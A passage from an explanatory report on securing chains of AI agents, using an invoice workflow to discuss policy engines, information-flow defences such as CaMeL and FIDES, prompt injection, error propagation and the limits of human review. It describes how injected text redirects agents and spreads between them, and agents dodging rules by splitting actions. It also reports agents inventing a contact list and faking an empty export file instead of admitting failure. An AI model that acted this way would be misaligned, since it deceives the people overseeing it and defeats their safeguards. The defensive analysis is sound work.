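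This affects the paper's risk budget, B, which caps the expected sum of the final scores of the organisation's tasks. The organisation should complete as much valuable work as it can within that budget. A budget of 0.1 means the organisation tolerates an expected 0.1 violating tasks at any moment. But an invoice that takes 12 of 40 permitted steps scores about 0.3 from the step limit alone. Fifty such invoices would total 15, or 150 times the budget, even if all were handled perfectly.

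The budget can also miss violations, because it uses only the score at a task's last step. If the agent emails a contract at step 8 and finishes with a harmless ledger entry, the data rule's final score is 0. The engine would need a separate rule that takes the earlier email into account.

The invoice company can use path-dependent rules without the probabilities. If every rule gives either 0 or 1, the formula blocks an action whenever any rule forbids it, and whether the rules are independent doesn't matter. Kaptein and colleagues expect most practical rules to take this form. The company could keep graded scores for choosing which invoices a clerk should look at first.

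### Labels that travel with the data

The data rule is crude because it applies to everything the agent does after reading the contract. An email that contains only an order number gets the same 0.6 as one that contains Harlow's prices. Information-flow control is more precise because it labels individual pieces of data, and the labels restrict where the data may go and what it may influence.

A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether an outsider could have written it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the restrictions of both. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a contract, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read an order, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

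*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two basic rules. An agent may take an action with real consequences only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. It may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The second rule would stop Harlow's prices from reaching a rival. The first rule blocks prompt injection, but a simple version of it would also block every invoice, because each one begins with an email from outside.

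A design that Willison proposed in 2023 works around this by using two models. A planning model receives only trusted instructions and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Its results go into variables, named containers that the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) acknowledges a flaw in the design. Suppose a user asks the system to find Bob's address in the meeting notes and send him a document. Malicious text in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The planner's steps stay the same, but the document goes to the attacker.

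CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, deals with this by also tracking the data. For an invoice, it would work roughly like this:

1. The planning model writes a short program before it has seen the invoice: extract the order number and amount, look up the order, compare the amounts and queue the payment.
2. The quarantined model extracts the number and amount.
3. The software that runs the program records that both values came from an outsider.
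4. Before it queues the payment, it checks the company's rules, for example that the amount equals the one on the order and that the bank account comes from the supplier record.

Malicious text in the invoice could change the extracted amount but could not add a step that emails a contract. The changed amount would then fail the comparison.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives the planner more freedom. The planner can read a variable's contents if it needs them to decide what to do next, but it can then no longer take actions that require a trusted decision. It can also ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, and the answer gives an attacker much less room to influence the planner than free text would.

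### Security gained and work lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and malicious instructions planted in the data. With GPT-4o, an undefended agent carried out 152 injected tasks. The best existing filter reduced this to 20. FIDES allowed 21 with its rule checks off and none with them on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes with the checks on, but the researchers inspected these and judged that they weren't real.

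A plain agent with the same checks also allowed no attacks. The checks therefore provide the security, and the rest of FIDES recovers some of the work that the checks would otherwise prevent. These are the percentages of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Setting | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
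| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, but the planner in that comparison also has checks. FIDES's completion rate is 34 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's, on a simple average of the four settings. A stronger model narrows the gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

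Many of the banking failures were intentional, because those tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which is also how an injection attack works. In 44% of the banking tasks, the right next step depended on what the agent found in the data. A company can't expect labels to keep its agents safe if it wants them to act on whatever an email asks for.

Results for CaMeL vary with the set-up. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks run without an attack. SecureClaw, a rival system built by the researchers who ran the comparison, completed 59, but CaMeL had the lowest rate of successful attacks.

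In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the system completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others, the rules allowed the plan, but it didn't do what the user wanted. Better models should fix many of those failures, but the tasks that the rules blocked would need different rules or a person's approval.

*CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole plan before it runs, so it can enforce obligations as well as prohibitions, such as "the agent must resolve or escalate every ticket it opens". The invoice company could require that every update to a supplier's balance lead to a queued payment or a handoff to a clerk. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe security plans, *CaMeLoT* caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express, so the test shows what the extra check can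 do but doesn't measure how often a company would need it.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparisons are unfair to these systems because the benchmarks don't count requests for human approval. In a real company, an undefended agent would normally have to ask a person before any consequential action. When the researchers counted these requests, even basic information-flow control needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals without completing fewer tasks. Their own system, Prudentia, needed up to 1.9 times fewer than FIDES.

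Prudentia avoids some of these approvals by asking a person to vouch for the data instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. But if the user overlooks a malicious line in that email, they have also authorised whatever actions that line causes. The invoice company should not let clerks vouch for suppliers' emails.

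The protection can also fail when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent each ran CaMeL. The orchestrator correctly treated the database agent's answer as untrusted, but included it in a written request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it followed an instruction planted in the database and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider.

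The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The failure is rare among standard attacks, but an attacker who knows about it can deliberately try to cause it. The invoice agents should therefore pass amounts and order numbers in fixed fields, never in written requests.

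A benchmark score of zero does not rule out successful attacks. By the 3/n rule from the discussion of testing, no successes in 629 attempts would still be compatible with a success rate of almost 0.5%, even if future attacks resembled those in the test. The better reason to trust these systems is their design, which keeps the malicious text from the planner. That reason holds only as long as the labels are right and every action goes through the checks.

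### What defeats the rules

AgentDojo's data came without labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it. The experiment therefore shows that the rules work when the labels are correct, but it doesn't test whether a company can label its data correctly without knowing where attacks will come from. At the invoice company, for example, a free-text "notes" field in the supplier record looks internal, but it is as dangerous as suppliers' emails if suppliers can edit it through a web portal.

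FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. *PACE* (2026) concerns systems in which attackers can write descriptions that the planner reads, so malicious text reaches the one component the design is supposed to protect. A company that connects its agents to outside tools should have someone review each tool's description, and again whenever it changes.

Data can be wrong even when its labels are correct. A malicious email can cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary or the wrong delivery date, and no rule will block the result if it goes only to people allowed to read it. The invoice company can check amounts against a purchase order, but many tasks have no such reference.

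The engine also has to sit between the agent and its tools, because an agent that calls it voluntarily can skip the call and act unchecked. An agent that can run code may still get around the engine, so Kaptein and colleagues would remove code execution for high-risk uses or confine it to a closed environment. They also assume that agents don't plan around the rules, for example by splitting a forbidden action into steps that each score low, but they call this assumption fragile.

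With some vendors' agents, the company receives logs but cannot intercept actions. It can run the same rules on the logs, but it will learn about the leaked contract only after the email has been sent. Large platforms increasingly offer their own checks. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026) lists policy controls from Amazon, Google and others, but describes the products as vendor-specific and fragmented. If the intake agent runs on one platform and the payment agent on another, neither platform's engine may have the shared record required for an information barrier.

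Planning every step in advance is also much harder for agents that operate a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such agents averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. The invoice workflow, with 12 calls in a fixed order, is closer to the AgentDojo plans.

Rules that are too strict can also fail, because people work around them. If the engine keeps stopping legitimate invoices, a clerk may paste them into an ordinary chatbot or enter the payments by hand, and the company then has neither a check nor a record. Kaptein and colleagues say that where regulation requires guarantees, work must stop when the engine is unavailable. Each hour of downtime would then hold up 250 of the company's invoices, and someone will want to switch the checks off.

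One remedy is to offer the agent a permitted way forward. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that works out which missing step or authorisation would make a blocked action acceptable. An agent that can't queue a payment because the bank details changed recently could then ask for the missing confirmation instead of giving up or trying variations of the payment.

The company should also test new rules before enforcing them. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that the engine at first only record what it would have blocked. Over ten working days, the company would process 20,000 invoices. If a rule flagged 1% of them, a clerk could check all 200 in about ten hours and tell the head of accounts payable how many were legitimate.

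## Chains of agents: how errors and instructions spread

In a chain, each agent starts from what the previous one passed on, so it may use an earlier agent's mistake as evidence. A policy engine can stop the payment agent from queuing an unauthorised payment, but it can't detect that the amount is wrong because another agent left something out.

### What each handoff leaves out

Suppose Harlow Paper emails a scanned invoice for 100 boxes of paper at $40 each, or $4,000 in total. The order number is smudged and could be 4418 or 4413. The email adds that 20 of the boxes will follow next week. The company pays only for goods that have arrived, so for now it should pay $3,200. In this illustrative case, the agents pass the work along in ordinary prose:

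| Handoff | What it carries | What it omits | What it leaves to interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent to matching agent: "Harlow Paper, order 4418, $4,000, contract price fine" | Supplier, order, total, price check | The smudged number; the 20 missing boxes | Whether anyone has checked the quantity |
| Matching agent to payment agent: "Matches order 4418 for $4,000, part delivery on file" | Order, total | That only 80 boxes arrived | Whether to pay in full, pay for part or wait |
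| Payment agent to the person who releases the queue: "Harlow Paper, $4,000" | Supplier, amount | Everything about the delivery | Whether the amount reflects what arrived |

The payment agent queues a $4,000 payment, although none of the agents has written anything false. Reid and colleagues describe a similar failure in a travel-booking system. A contractor asks for a flight to a conference, and the request reaches the booking agent without a departure airport or a class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong city.

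They recommend structured handoffs, in which the sending agent fills in a form with fixed fields and ordinary software checks it. For the Harlow invoice, the matching agent's form might have fields for the order number, the price per box, the boxes billed and the boxes delivered. If the last field is empty, the software returns the form to the matching agent instead of passing it on to the payment agent. Once the matching agent has looked up the delivery and entered 80, the software multiplies that by $40 and passes on $3,200. If 3% of invoices still had an empty field after a second attempt, 60 a day would go to a clerk, which would take three hours at three minutes each.

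A form captures only what its designer thought to ask for. This one has no field for "20 boxes will follow", so nobody prepares for the second payment. An agent may also make up a value to get past a required field, so the form must accept "unknown" as an answer, and that answer must stop the invoice. Attaching the original email would fill some of the gaps, but it would also expose the payment agent to any malicious text in the email.

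Forms can even introduce errors. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, found this when they simulated several kinds of office work at Microsoft and two universities. In one simulation, agents passed information about a customer's discount through a summary, a sales database, a forecast and an email. During one run, a finance manager said that he personally leaned towards an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. The summary omitted that caveat, the database recorded the request as reviewed, and the email to the customer described the discount as approved.

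Across 150 runs with ten models, 38 of the final emails misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. The approval status was wrong in 2% of the first summaries but 29% of the first database entries. However, 94% of the first summaries misstated how firm the information was. A status field probably makes such errors more likely by forcing a vague statement into a definite category. The invoice company's forms should therefore allow values such as "discussed, no decision" and link each value to the document it came from.

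### Three agents that are each right 98% of the time

If each of the three agents handles an invoice correctly 98% of the time, their errors are independent, and nothing corrects them, about 94% of invoices (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98) come out right. At 2,000 invoices a day, about 118 are wrong.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a bad scan or an unusual contract can confuse all three agents. This doesn't necessarily increase the number of wrong invoices. If each agent still has an overall error rate of 2% and all three fail on the same 40 invoices, only 40 are wrong, compared with 120 if they never fail on the same invoice. The estimate that assumes independence is therefore close to the worst case for a chain without checks. Shared errors are a problem when the company relies on one agent to catch another's mistakes, because both may fail on the same invoice.

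Evidence on how often later agents correct earlier ones is mixed. Barrak (2025) studied a chain in which one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. Reid and colleagues report that, in this study, a flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain that settled on a confident estimate because its later stages never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

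The newer results from Ma and colleagues are less bleak in the discount simulation, where the workflow caught 60 of 96 errors before they reached the customer. In another simulation, a specialist agent gave out restricted data 73 times, and a second agent relayed 70 of those disclosures to someone who wasn't allowed to see them. The invoice company should count on a correction only where the later agent has separate evidence. The matching agent can check a misread order number against the purchase orders, but the payment agent cannot detect a wrong delivery figure.

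*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents the largest collection of such failures and sorts them into 14 types in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the collection contains 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks, and a language model labelled them. About a third of the failures were problems between agents, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification.

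These shares break down failures by cause, so a company can't use them to estimate how often its own workflow will fail. The tasks were mostly coding, mathematics and general assistance, and the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old. The types of failure remain more relevant than the shares, since Ma and colleagues observed lost qualifications and skipped checks in models as recent as GPT-5.6 Terra.

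### When a second opinion repeats the mistake

Having a second agent check an unreliable agent's work works best if the two make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do so. They took existing answers to multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer.

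| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Reid and colleagues attribute the 60% figure to more than 350 models, but it comes from the smaller set. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that buying two of the best models gives less protection than it appears to.

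*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not identify which one.

Suppose the invoice company has a second model read every invoice and accepts a reading only when both models agree. The intake agent misreads 40 invoices a day. If the second model had a 2% error rate and its errors were independent, it would misread fewer than one of those 40 on average. But if poor scans caused it to misread 20 of them, and the two models gave the same wrong reading in 60% of those cases, 12 misread invoices a day would pass the check. The 60% figure comes from multiple-choice questions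 and may be too high for invoice amounts, which can be wrong in many more ways. The company would have to measure how often the two models make the same error on its own invoices.

Using a model to grade other models has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues found that such a judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Using ordinary software to compare the amount with the purchase order is a better check, since the order doesn't depend on any reading of the scan.

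Agents that discuss a question can also persuade each other to accept a wrong answer. Developers train models to be agreeable, and Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which agents moved towards the majority view. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* includes a case in which agents criticised one another's answers until the group abandoned a correct minority view.

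Rank has a similar effect. In a simulated incident review by Ma and colleagues, someone falsely blamed an outside vendor. The reviewing agents repeated the accusation in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern and in 20% when it came from a vice-president with power over them. Reid and colleagues suggest having agents answer before they see others' answers. In the invoice workflow, the matching agent should therefore make its comparison without being told that the intake agent considers the invoice "fine".

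### The contact list that never existed

AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. Each agent has its own computer, email account and lasting memory. In mid-2025, according to Reid and colleagues, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list. Claude Sonnet found nothing, but instead of saying so, it created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list of 93 people.

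The other agents took the file's existence as proof that the list was real. They searched for the contacts for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

A false statement saved in a file stays where other agents will find it, whereas one made in a chat can scroll out of view. An agent that opens the file later doesn't see that the search failed and that the content was invented. Its notes about the file then look like further evidence that the statement is true. Ma and colleagues found a related pattern when they had an auditing agent examine 100 traces from Cemri and colleagues' collection. Later agents often turned an earlier agent's error or uncertainty into an established fact.

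The invoice company could create a false record in the same way. Suppose the matching agent can't find a delivery entry and writes "delivery presumably complete" in the ledger's notes. The payment agent shortens this to "delivered". Next month, the matching agent reads earlier invoices from Harlow Paper, finds "delivered" and concludes that the missing boxes arrived.

Marking the origin of each record would help. If the entry were labelled "matching agent, inferred, no source document", a later agent or clerk could distinguish it from a warehouse scan. But an agent may ignore the label, as the agents in AI Village ignored repeated corrections from people, so the company should use software that accepts only a warehouse scan as proof of delivery.

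Origin labels also have limits that software can't remove. They record who made an entry and from what, but the entry can still be wrong, for example if a warehouse worker scans the wrong pallet. An agent that summarises a labelled entry in its memory may drop the label. In AI Village, a label on the empty file would have come too late to prevent o3's original claim, which the other agents had already accepted. The group included models from different companies, and that didn't prevent the failure either.

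### Instructions that copy themselves

Malicious instructions can travel along the same routes as errors. Lee and Tiwari (2024) use the term prompt infection for an injected instruction that makes each agent pass it on to the next. An intake agent might follow an instruction in a supplier's email to copy that instruction into its handoff, which the payment agent then reads. If an agent also saves the instruction in the supplier record, every agent that opens the record for later invoices will read it too.

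Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts to inject instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a public social platform for AI agents, including 60 duplicate posts from a single account. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed. The remedy is again to use fixed fields, with no free-text "comments" field for agents to read.

An accidental fault can also make an attack possible. In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a small fault in the orchestrator makes agents keep replanning and handing off vague tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent output, and others accept it. In this state, an agent picks a malicious outside tool, and the tool's instructions spread to another agent and expose sensitive data.

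### Testing the whole chain

Agents that each pass their own tests can still fail together, because some rules apply to their combined actions. Ma and colleagues simulated a company with five customer service agents. Each could grant credit up to its own limit, but the company also capped the total for each customer. The agents could look up earlier payments, yet the total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, at least once with each of the ten models. When the researchers increased the pressure to perform, the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often.

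The invoice workflow has a similar weakness. Suppose Harlow Paper has an order worth $9,000 and sends three invoices for $4,000 each, all below an automatic payment limit of $5,000. If the company processes them at the same time in separate contexts, each copy of the matching agent reads $9,000 as available and approves its invoice, so the company queues $12,000 in payments. Testing one invoice at a time would not reveal this. To prevent it, the ledger has to reserve each invoice's amount against the order before another invoice can use the same money.

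A whole-system test uses all the agents, connectors and rules in the configuration that the company plans to run, but with a copy of the data and no route to the bank. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with few agents and a limited set of actions, then making the test more realistic. They also recommend planting faults at the boundaries between components. The invoice company could use these:

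| Planted fault | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| The intake form has no order number | The form stops and goes back |
| Someone changes one digit of the amount between agents | The comparison with the order fails |
| Three invoices claim the same order at once | The ledger refuses the one that exceeds the order |
| The ledger says "delivered", but only on an agent's word | No payment until there is a warehouse scan |
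| The matching agent stops responding | The invoice waits |
| A handoff contains an instruction to pay twice | The queue contains one payment |

The test should compare the final payment with the original invoice, the order and the delivery. A test that checked only whether each agent completed its part would have passed the $4,000 payment to Harlow Paper. The company also has to run each case several times, which becomes expensive as the number of agents grows.

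A workflow also needs a full retest after a successful repair. Ma and colleagues had AI agents diagnose the failures in five simulations and change the workflow's controls, then ran each repaired version 20 times with a single model. The original failures fell to 3 in 100 runs, all in the discount simulation. The customer credit cap held in all 20 of its runs, although by the 3/n rule the true failure rate could be as high as about 15%. New audits of the 100 runs also produced 30 findings beyond the targeted failures. Because the researchers designed the simulations to provoke particular failures, the original failure rates are not estimates of how common such failures are in companies.

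Few companies seem to have a standard way to run such tests. *MAESTRO* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly 75% of teams running multi-agent systems evaluated them without benchmarks. Those teams may have tested their systems in other ways, such as having people read the output.

### When a supplier's agent answers the email

A company can test the whole chain only if it controls every agent in it. Reid and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, therefore sort deployments into three tiers according to the rules that all the interacting agents share:

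| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis for trust | Example from the invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, for every agent | It knows where each agent came from | The company's own agents process an invoice |
| Federated governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform they all use | The shared rules | Harlow Paper's agent answers under terms that both companies have signed |
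| Open environment | Nobody, for the system as a whole | Verification, or none | An unknown supplier's agent answers |

The company can change tier without changing its software. Suppose its intake agent has an email tool and asks Harlow Paper for the smudged order number. If a person at Harlow answers, the company still governs every agent involved. If Harlow uses an agent to answer its email, the company can't inspect or switch off that agent, and without agreed terms the exchange falls into the open tier. The two replies may look the same, and the company has no reliable way to make suppliers disclose whether an agent wrote them.

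This is not yet common practice. Reid and colleagues note that Pactum's agents already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but that people still handle the suppliers' side.

Some failures become worse when a second organisation is involved. Even in a structured form, "delivered" may mean that the goods have left Harlow's warehouse, while the company takes it to mean that they have arrived. The two agents also serve different interests, so Harlow's agent may claim a delivery is complete to get paid sooner.

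*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares such failures with the types that Cemri and colleagues identified inside a single system. A few of those types, such as a lost conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. Others may no longer count as failures. For example, the matching agent would be failing if it withheld a price from the payment agent, but the company may want it to withhold that price from Harlow's agent.

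Under federated governance, the companies can define terms such as "delivered" in their contract, agree on a message format and test their agents together. They can also require both agents to confirm the terms of a commitment before it takes effect, and set a period in which either company can cancel. In the open tier, the company can only restrict its own side. It should not let its agent debate with a stranger's, because Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which one persuasive adversary cut the accuracy of a group of debating agents by 10 to 40 percentage points.

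When an order number is missing, the company needs very little from the supplier. Its software can send a fixed question, accept one reply that contains only a number in the right format, and check that the order belongs to that supplier and matches the goods and quantity. Anything else goes to a clerk. The company might negotiate fuller arrangements with its 50 long-standing suppliers, but it can hardly do so with all 1,500, so it should design the email tool for the open tier.

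## What human review can and cannot catch

Under nearly every control described so far, a clerk handles the hard cases, such as an invoice that doesn't match its order, a handoff form with an empty field or a supplier's reply in the wrong format. How much the clerk can correct depends on when the case arrives, how many others arrive with it and what the clerk can see.

### Before, during or after the action

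An organisation can have people approve each action before it runs, watch the agents with the power to interrupt them, or check a sample of finished work. In the invoice workflow, these forms of oversight differ as follows:

| Form | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | One proposed call, such as "queue $4,000 to Harlow Paper", and whatever the software displays with it | That action, but nothing the agents have already read or written |
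| Monitoring with the power to interrupt | Totals, alarms and a fast stream of calls | Later actions, but usually not the one that set off the alarm |
| Sample checks afterwards | The full record of a few invoices, including the result | A repetition of the error |

Approval is the only form of review that guarantees someone could have stopped a particular action, but it often gives the reviewer the least context. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a violation may already have occurred in the steps before the request. By the time a clerk sees a proposed payment, for example, the intake agent may have read a contract it had no reason to open, and refusing the payment won't undo that. An attacker can also lead an agent to the approval request through steps that each look innocent.

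Monitoring works only if people have time to react. Agents that make 24,000 tool calls over eight hours average 50 a minute, so a clerk at a dashboard can follow totals and alarms but can't read the calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for only about 45 seconds before it stopped or the user interrupted it.

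Reviewers learn the most from a sample check, because they can compare the payment with the original email, the order and the delivery. The check normally comes too late to prevent a loss, but the invoice company can avoid this by checking its sample before anyone releases the day's payments.

### Forty hours of review a day

Suppose, again using illustrative figures, that the invoice company sends 5% of its 24,000 daily actions to reviewers for approval. That is 1,200 actions, far more than the 100 daily payments that needed approval in the earlier example, because it includes reads and ledger entries. At two minutes each, they take 40 hours to review, which requires seven reviewers working six hours a day. Suppose also that 1% of the reviewed actions and 0.05% of the others are harmful.

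| Actions | Harmful per day | Missed if reviewers catch 80% | Missed if reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 reviewed | 12 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 22,800 not reviewed | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| All 24,000 | 23.4 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

Even perfect reviewers would miss 11.4 harmful actions a day, because those actions never enter the review queue. Which actions the company chooses to review therefore matters more than how well people review them. The selection rule in this example is good, because an action in the queue is 20 times as likely to be harmful as one outside it. If the company had picked its 1,200 actions at random, they would have included only about 1.2 harmful ones, and reviewers who catch 80% would have stopped about one a day instead of 9.6.

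Reviewing more actions helps very little. Another 1,200 from the unreviewed group would contain 0.6 harmful ones. If the same seven people also checked these, at one minute per action, a drop in their detection rate from 80% to 76% would cancel the gain. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes this effect for AI agents in general. Each approval request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so asking more often can make a system less safe, and the safest approach is to ask about fewer than all actions.

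A better rule for selecting which actions to review would stop more harmful ones. If the company could identify half of the 11.4 harmful actions a day that reviewers never see, and put them in the queue in place of harmless ones, the workload would stay the same. Reviewers who catch 80% of the harmful actions they see would then stop about 4.6 more a day.

Nobody knows the 0.05% rate in advance. To estimate it, the company has to check unreviewed actions at random. At that rate, it would find one harmful action in every 2,000 it checked, which would take about 67 hours at two minutes each. Random checks catch few errors for the time they take, but without them the company can't tell whether its selection rule works. The count also weights all harmful actions equally, while a real rule should give more weight to a $40,000 payment than to a $40 one.

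### How well reviewers detect planted errors

The 80% in the example is generous. Research on automation bias predates language models, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two of the older works. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the people in charge lose their skills. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

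*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested human oversight of a coding agent. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks in two rounds. In one task per round, the agent's code violated a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that those checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 such faults in the first round. In the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, they fixed 18 of 35. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review worked.

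Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of faults and beginners fixed 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, and one of 11 when a correct task came in between. A failure may therefore make people more careful only briefly, though 11 tasks from six people are very weak evidence. The experiment took place in a laboratory, and no participant was responsible for a real payment.

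Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test with a worse result. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in an artificial environment. Once per session, the software replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Their detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

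Anthropic used this result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, so an accounts clerk might be more careful. But a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a payment for 100 boxes when only 80 arrived. If the invoice company's reviewers performed like the testers, they would spend 40 hours on the queue and stop fewer than two of its 12 harmful actions.

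### Approvals and interruptions in practice

Approval fatigue is when people get so many requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic and Perplexity both told NIST that it was a core weakness of per-action approval, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The best data on it come from Claude Code, which until recently asked for permission before most actions by default.

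Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's August 2026 post puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove inattention, because most commands are harmless. In the invoice example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the actions. Better evidence of fatigue is that people avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting certain shell commands run without approval, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

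In the February study, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

That reading is plausible, but the data can't confirm it, because experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with preventing harm. In 32% of cases users wanted to supply missing information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow or doing too much. The study counts how often people stepped in but not how many harmful actions they let pass.

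Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls by agents its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex goals (67%) than for simple ones (87%). Claude made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the shares as upper limits. The data cover one provider, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can run the code to see if it works, while a clerk checking an unusual supplier contract has no similarly quick test.

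### When the volume of work doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output with AI. The study measured pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they become part of the product.

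Pull requests per developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. The total tripled because the workforce also grew, while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed in three ways:

- The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without a word.
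- The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The cause seems to have been volume more than special trust in AI. AI-written changes were just as likely to get a human review as other code by the same developer in the same month. They also received slightly more comments and took about 20% longer to get through review.

The study doesn't show how many faults the thinner review let through. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But reversals don't account for defects that nobody noticed or code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI, and developers chose when to start using it. A reviewer who approved a change without commenting may still have read it carefully.

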